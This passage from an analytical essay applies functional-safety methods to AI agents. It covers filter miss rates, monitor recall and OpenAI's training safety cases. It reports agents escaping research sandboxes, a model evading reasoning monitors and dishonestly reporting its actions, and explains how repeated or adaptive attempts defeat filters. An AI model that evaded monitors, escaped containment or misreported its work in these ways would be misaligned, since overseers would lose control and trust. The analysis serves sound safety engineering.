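| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

To keep the probability of missing at least one of 100 attempts at 1%, the filter may miss only about one attempt in 10,000. With a camera monitoring a robot cell, repetition instead lowers the chance of missing a person, because each additional picture gives the detector another chance to detect them.

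If a filter blocks 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are rarely independent. If someone sends the same text 100 times to a filter that always gives the same answer, the 100 attempts count as one. Someone who learns from each refusal will have a better chance than 63%. The average can also hide a kind of request that the filter never blocks. Suppose the 1% of the test set that the filter misses is all one rare kind of request. Anyone who discovers this kind will get through every time until the developer corrects the filter.

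Attackers are a serious problem for the statistics of failure-free testing, which assume that each test case is as likely in testing as in use, because attackers choose unlikely cases. Testers can better measure resistance to attack by hiring people to search for failures and recording how many of those people succeed within a stated number of attempts.

Even without malicious intent, an agent whose deletion fails may try another way because its task is unfinished. If it makes five different attempts at each wrong deletion, a filter with a 1% miss rate per attempt lets through 4.9% of wrong deletions. The safety case should therefore count the whole task as one demand.

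Ordinary software can limit the number of attempts. If a counter suspends an account after three blocked requests, that account's chance of getting a request through falls to about 3%. Someone with 34 accounts still has 102 attempts, so a safety case for a public service should credit the counter only if accounts are hard to obtain. The counter works better for the company's own agent, which has a single account.

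False alarms accumulate in the same way. A monitor that wrongly stops 1% of harmless steps would interrupt 63% of faultless tasks that take 100 steps. Users would probably ask for a less sensitive monitor, which would miss more harmful steps.

### No stable demand rate and no agreed levels

In the gas plant, engineers could estimate how often leaks occur and expect the figure to hold for years, but the number of wrong deletion requests depends on how much the company uses the agent and which model runs it. If the company makes ten times as many requests, the contract check lets through 0.2 wrong deletions a year, twice the limit, although no component has changed. If a new model also makes five times as many mistakes, the figure rises to one a year. The safety case should state the number of requests it covers, and ordinary software should block requests beyond that number. The company should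 also remeasure the error rate before it changes the model.

The integrity scale of IEC 61508 does not fit this case well. The company's requirement allows one failure in 200 wrong requests, which is in the SIL 2 band for low demand. But the check faces 20 wrong requests a year, and the high-demand band applies to anything above one. The allowed 0.1 failures a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, slightly too many even for SIL 1 in that band. If there were ten times as many wrong requests, the check could fail on only one in 2,000 to meet the same hourly target. An engineer who quoted only the SIL would not notice that the check had become harder to build.

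AI developers define levels too, but these describe how much harm a model could do, much like the severity rating in ISO 26262. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks, and at the Critical threshold the risks must be sufficiently minimised during development too. The thresholds determine when safeguards become necessary, but "sufficiently" does not specify how often those safeguards may fail. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether to accept them.

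Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science needed for such targets barely exists. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She therefore worries that people are talking about auditing safety cases before there is enough evidence to audit. Her objection applies most strongly to risks that arise from a model's own intentions, and much less to a contract check, which anyone can test with known customers.

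A safety case is possible without agreed levels, provided it specifies the conditions of use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise ties the argument to a given deployment context. For an agent, that context has to include its permissions, the number of actions it may take, and who can send it text.

### How OpenAI divides its reliance

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives more detail than most accounts of AI safety about which safeguards a developer relies on. The company says it depends more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, because it cannot yet fully rely on *alignment*, the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. Alignment and system-level controls become more important once people use the model more widely.

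Alignment is an unusual safeguard because it is a property of the agent itself. It resembles safer design, the first step of risk reduction in ISO 12100, such as fitting a machine with a weaker motor. Engineers can measure the motor's force, but they have to infer alignment from tests. Because they cannot remove alignment to see what happens, they have to ask whether the safety argument would still hold if the model were misaligned.

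The main document on training is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It proposes structured safety documentation before any large run of reinforcement learning continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

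The documentation must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI wants developers to repair training tasks that reward cheating, and to attack their own sandboxes repeatedly to find gaps. The monitors should have high recall for known kinds of misbehaviour. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an affected run must pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within the time limit. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing all affected runs at once if someone finds a new problem, such as a security hole, that could invalidate the safety case.

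Under these rules, the monitors are protective measures during training because the safety argument depends on their alerts. If it did not, OpenAI would not stop an expensive run when an alert goes unanswered. The rules also state when the safety case can no longer rely on the monitors, which many safety cases for machinery leave out.

The role of monitoring is harder to determine for a released model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, then the company's most capable public model, calls alignment the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and monitoring "an additional layer of protection". Taken literally, this makes the monitors risk reducers. OpenAI nevertheless applies them whenever outside users run Astra with tools, which takes significant computing power. Using that much computation does not prove reliance on the monitors, since a developer may add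 a safeguard merely to make the risk as low as practicable. A rule to suspend the service whenever the monitors are out of order would be clearer evidence of reliance, but the overview contains no such rule.

Whether monitoring is a core safety measure or an additional layer matters because Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the monitors in adversarial tests. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a worried reaction that calls reasoning monitoring "a core part of our misalignment safety". If that is right, monitoring should have received less credit in this release. If monitoring is only an additional layer, the argument for release can stand as long as the evidence for alignment is strong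 enough.

OpenAI's evidence includes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, its coding agent, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. For example, if Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor flagged 80 cases, while Astra misbehaved 80 times and the monitor flagged 40, the number of flags would halve but misbehaviour would fall by only a fifth. OpenAI could separate the two effects by planting known misbehaviour in both models' records and measuring how much of it the monitor detects.

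This example may be too pessimistic, because Astra also does better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, and in most of the tests where it evaded monitors, it had been instructed to do so. However, Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment tests. In its guidelines, OpenAI partly addresses this by asking developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested.

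OpenAI has also withdrawn credit for alignment. According to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking for permission. OpenAI could have released the model anyway if monitoring had carried enough credit to compensate, so the decision is good evidence that alignment is a protective measure for released models.

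Dishonesty of this kind also weakens the case for treating alignment and reasoning monitors as independent layers. A model that hides its actions from users is more likely to mislead a monitor that reads its reasoning, so an engineer should not multiply the failure probabilities of the two layers. Permission limits avoid this problem because they work the same way whatever the model writes.

### What OpenAI reports about its monitors

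Several times in 2026, OpenAI's agents got past the containment of their research environments and accessed outside systems without authorisation. The company has since published an unusual amount about how its monitors work.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes a system with several layers. The first consists of *activation probes*, small classifiers that read signals inside the model and are allowed more false alarms so that they miss fewer problems. A second model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For the largest training runs and OpenAI's own use of Codex, the second model reviews activity without waiting for the probes to flag it.

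OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes have passed. This sample is mainly useful for estimating how many problems the probes miss. Suppose the probes pass a million steps, and the reviewer finds ten real problems among the 50,000 it receives. The probes have then missed about 200 problems. As a safeguard, the sample reduces that number by only 5%. If the reviewer overlooks half the problems in its sample, the probes have actually missed about 400. People would have to check part of the reviewer's work to find this out.

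Response time limits how much credit a safety case can give a monitor that does not block actions before they happen. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (August 2026) reports a target of 30 minutes from first suspicion to alert. Staff are expected to pause the activity if the likely violation is serious and they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

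Pausing an agent is now much faster. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that ends a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Every research job in which an agent uses a model must be linked to an approved safety case, and conventional software checks that the job is still authorised before the model produces output for it. If Control Room becomes unavailable, all requests are denied, just as a machine stops when its safety controller loses power.

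Control Room can therefore meet much stricter requirements than the monitors that trigger it, but the whole chain is no more dependable than the monitors' detection, because a job that no monitor flags keeps running. Control Room also cuts off only the model's output, so a program that the agent has already started may continue.

A monitoring and response chain that takes up to an hour is too slow to save the first record from the record-deleting agent. An agent that deleted one record a second could remove 3,600 in that time. If ordinary software limited the agent to ten deletions an hour, the monitor could keep the loss to about ten. The monitor would then deserve some credit for limiting mass deletion, but still none for preventing single mistakes.

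Such a monitor is better suited to slower hazards. In Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI reports that it ran its new monitors on the records of an earlier incident. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the most serious breach. In a live incident in September, an alert came within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

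These results show that the monitors can work in time, but they justify very little credit. Two detections in two fair, independent tests would show only that the miss rate is below 78%, with 95% confidence. The replay was not a fair test, because OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards after the original incident. Business Today reports neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate, and detection times alone are not enough to calculate either rate, since missed incidents have no detection time.

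### Proposals for agent integrity levels

Current proposals for agents tend to supply either numerical targets or development rules, but not both.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to numerical targets. It rates AI systems in eight dimensions, including safety, robustness and human oversight, on a scale from 0 ("unacceptable") to 4 ("excellent"). For agents, the ratings cover the whole sequence of actions, not only the final answer. The framework does not combine the dimensions into one score by default, because good task results could then hide poor safety. Certain failures also override the normal rating. If the rate of unsafe actions is 0.20 or higher, the safety rating is 0. If the score for *confirmation gating*, presumably the share of cases in which the agent waits for a required approval, is below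 0.80, the oversight rating cannot exceed 1.

The overrides sensibly protect against averaging, but they are far too lenient to serve as integrity requirements for the record-deleting agent. Its unsafe-action rate is one in 500, or 0.002, which is a hundredth of the override threshold, yet the company has to reduce the risk by a factor of 200. An agent that asked for approval in 85% of cases would avoid the other override and make 1,500 deletions a year without asking. Unlike the rating, which describes how well a system performed in a test, an integrity level specifies how well it has to perform, given the harm and the other safeguards. Raza and colleagues do base the depth of evaluation on capability and risk, an idea they share with functional safety.

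Their statistics also need care when failures are rare. Each score comes with a bootstrap confidence interval, calculated by repeatedly resampling the test results. If 50 test runs contain no unsafe action, every resample contains none either, so a simple bootstrap gives an interval from 0 to 0. The formula for failure-free tests instead gives an upper limit of 5.8%.

Raza and colleagues rate the complete system, including its guardrails, so a good rating does not show which guardrail produced it. A company could run the evaluation twice, with and without a particular monitor, and compare the results. This would be a removal test for that monitor, though only in the situations evaluated. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to validate the framework in practice, and do not intend it to replace legal conformity assessment.

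OpenAI's training guidelines are closer to development rules, and several resemble the measures that IEC 61508 prescribes against systematic faults. A second staff member looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer, much as an author responds to defeaters. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader can each veto the training run. Nobody can alter the stored records of agents' actions.

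Two further rules address faults specific to trained models. Automated graders must not see a model's reasoning, since a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning could learn to hide its plans from the monitor. Developers must also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for instance to train or grade other models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Otherwise, one faulty model could pass its faults to both an agent and its monitor.

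These rules set no failure target and do not become stricter as the required risk reduction grows, so for now a company has to write its own requirement for each safeguard it relies on. For the contract check, the requirement could be that at most one wrong deletion in 200 gets through, with no more than 10,000 requests a year. It could also state that the agent must be unable to edit contracts and that the company must test the check again on the agent's actual mistakes after every change of model.
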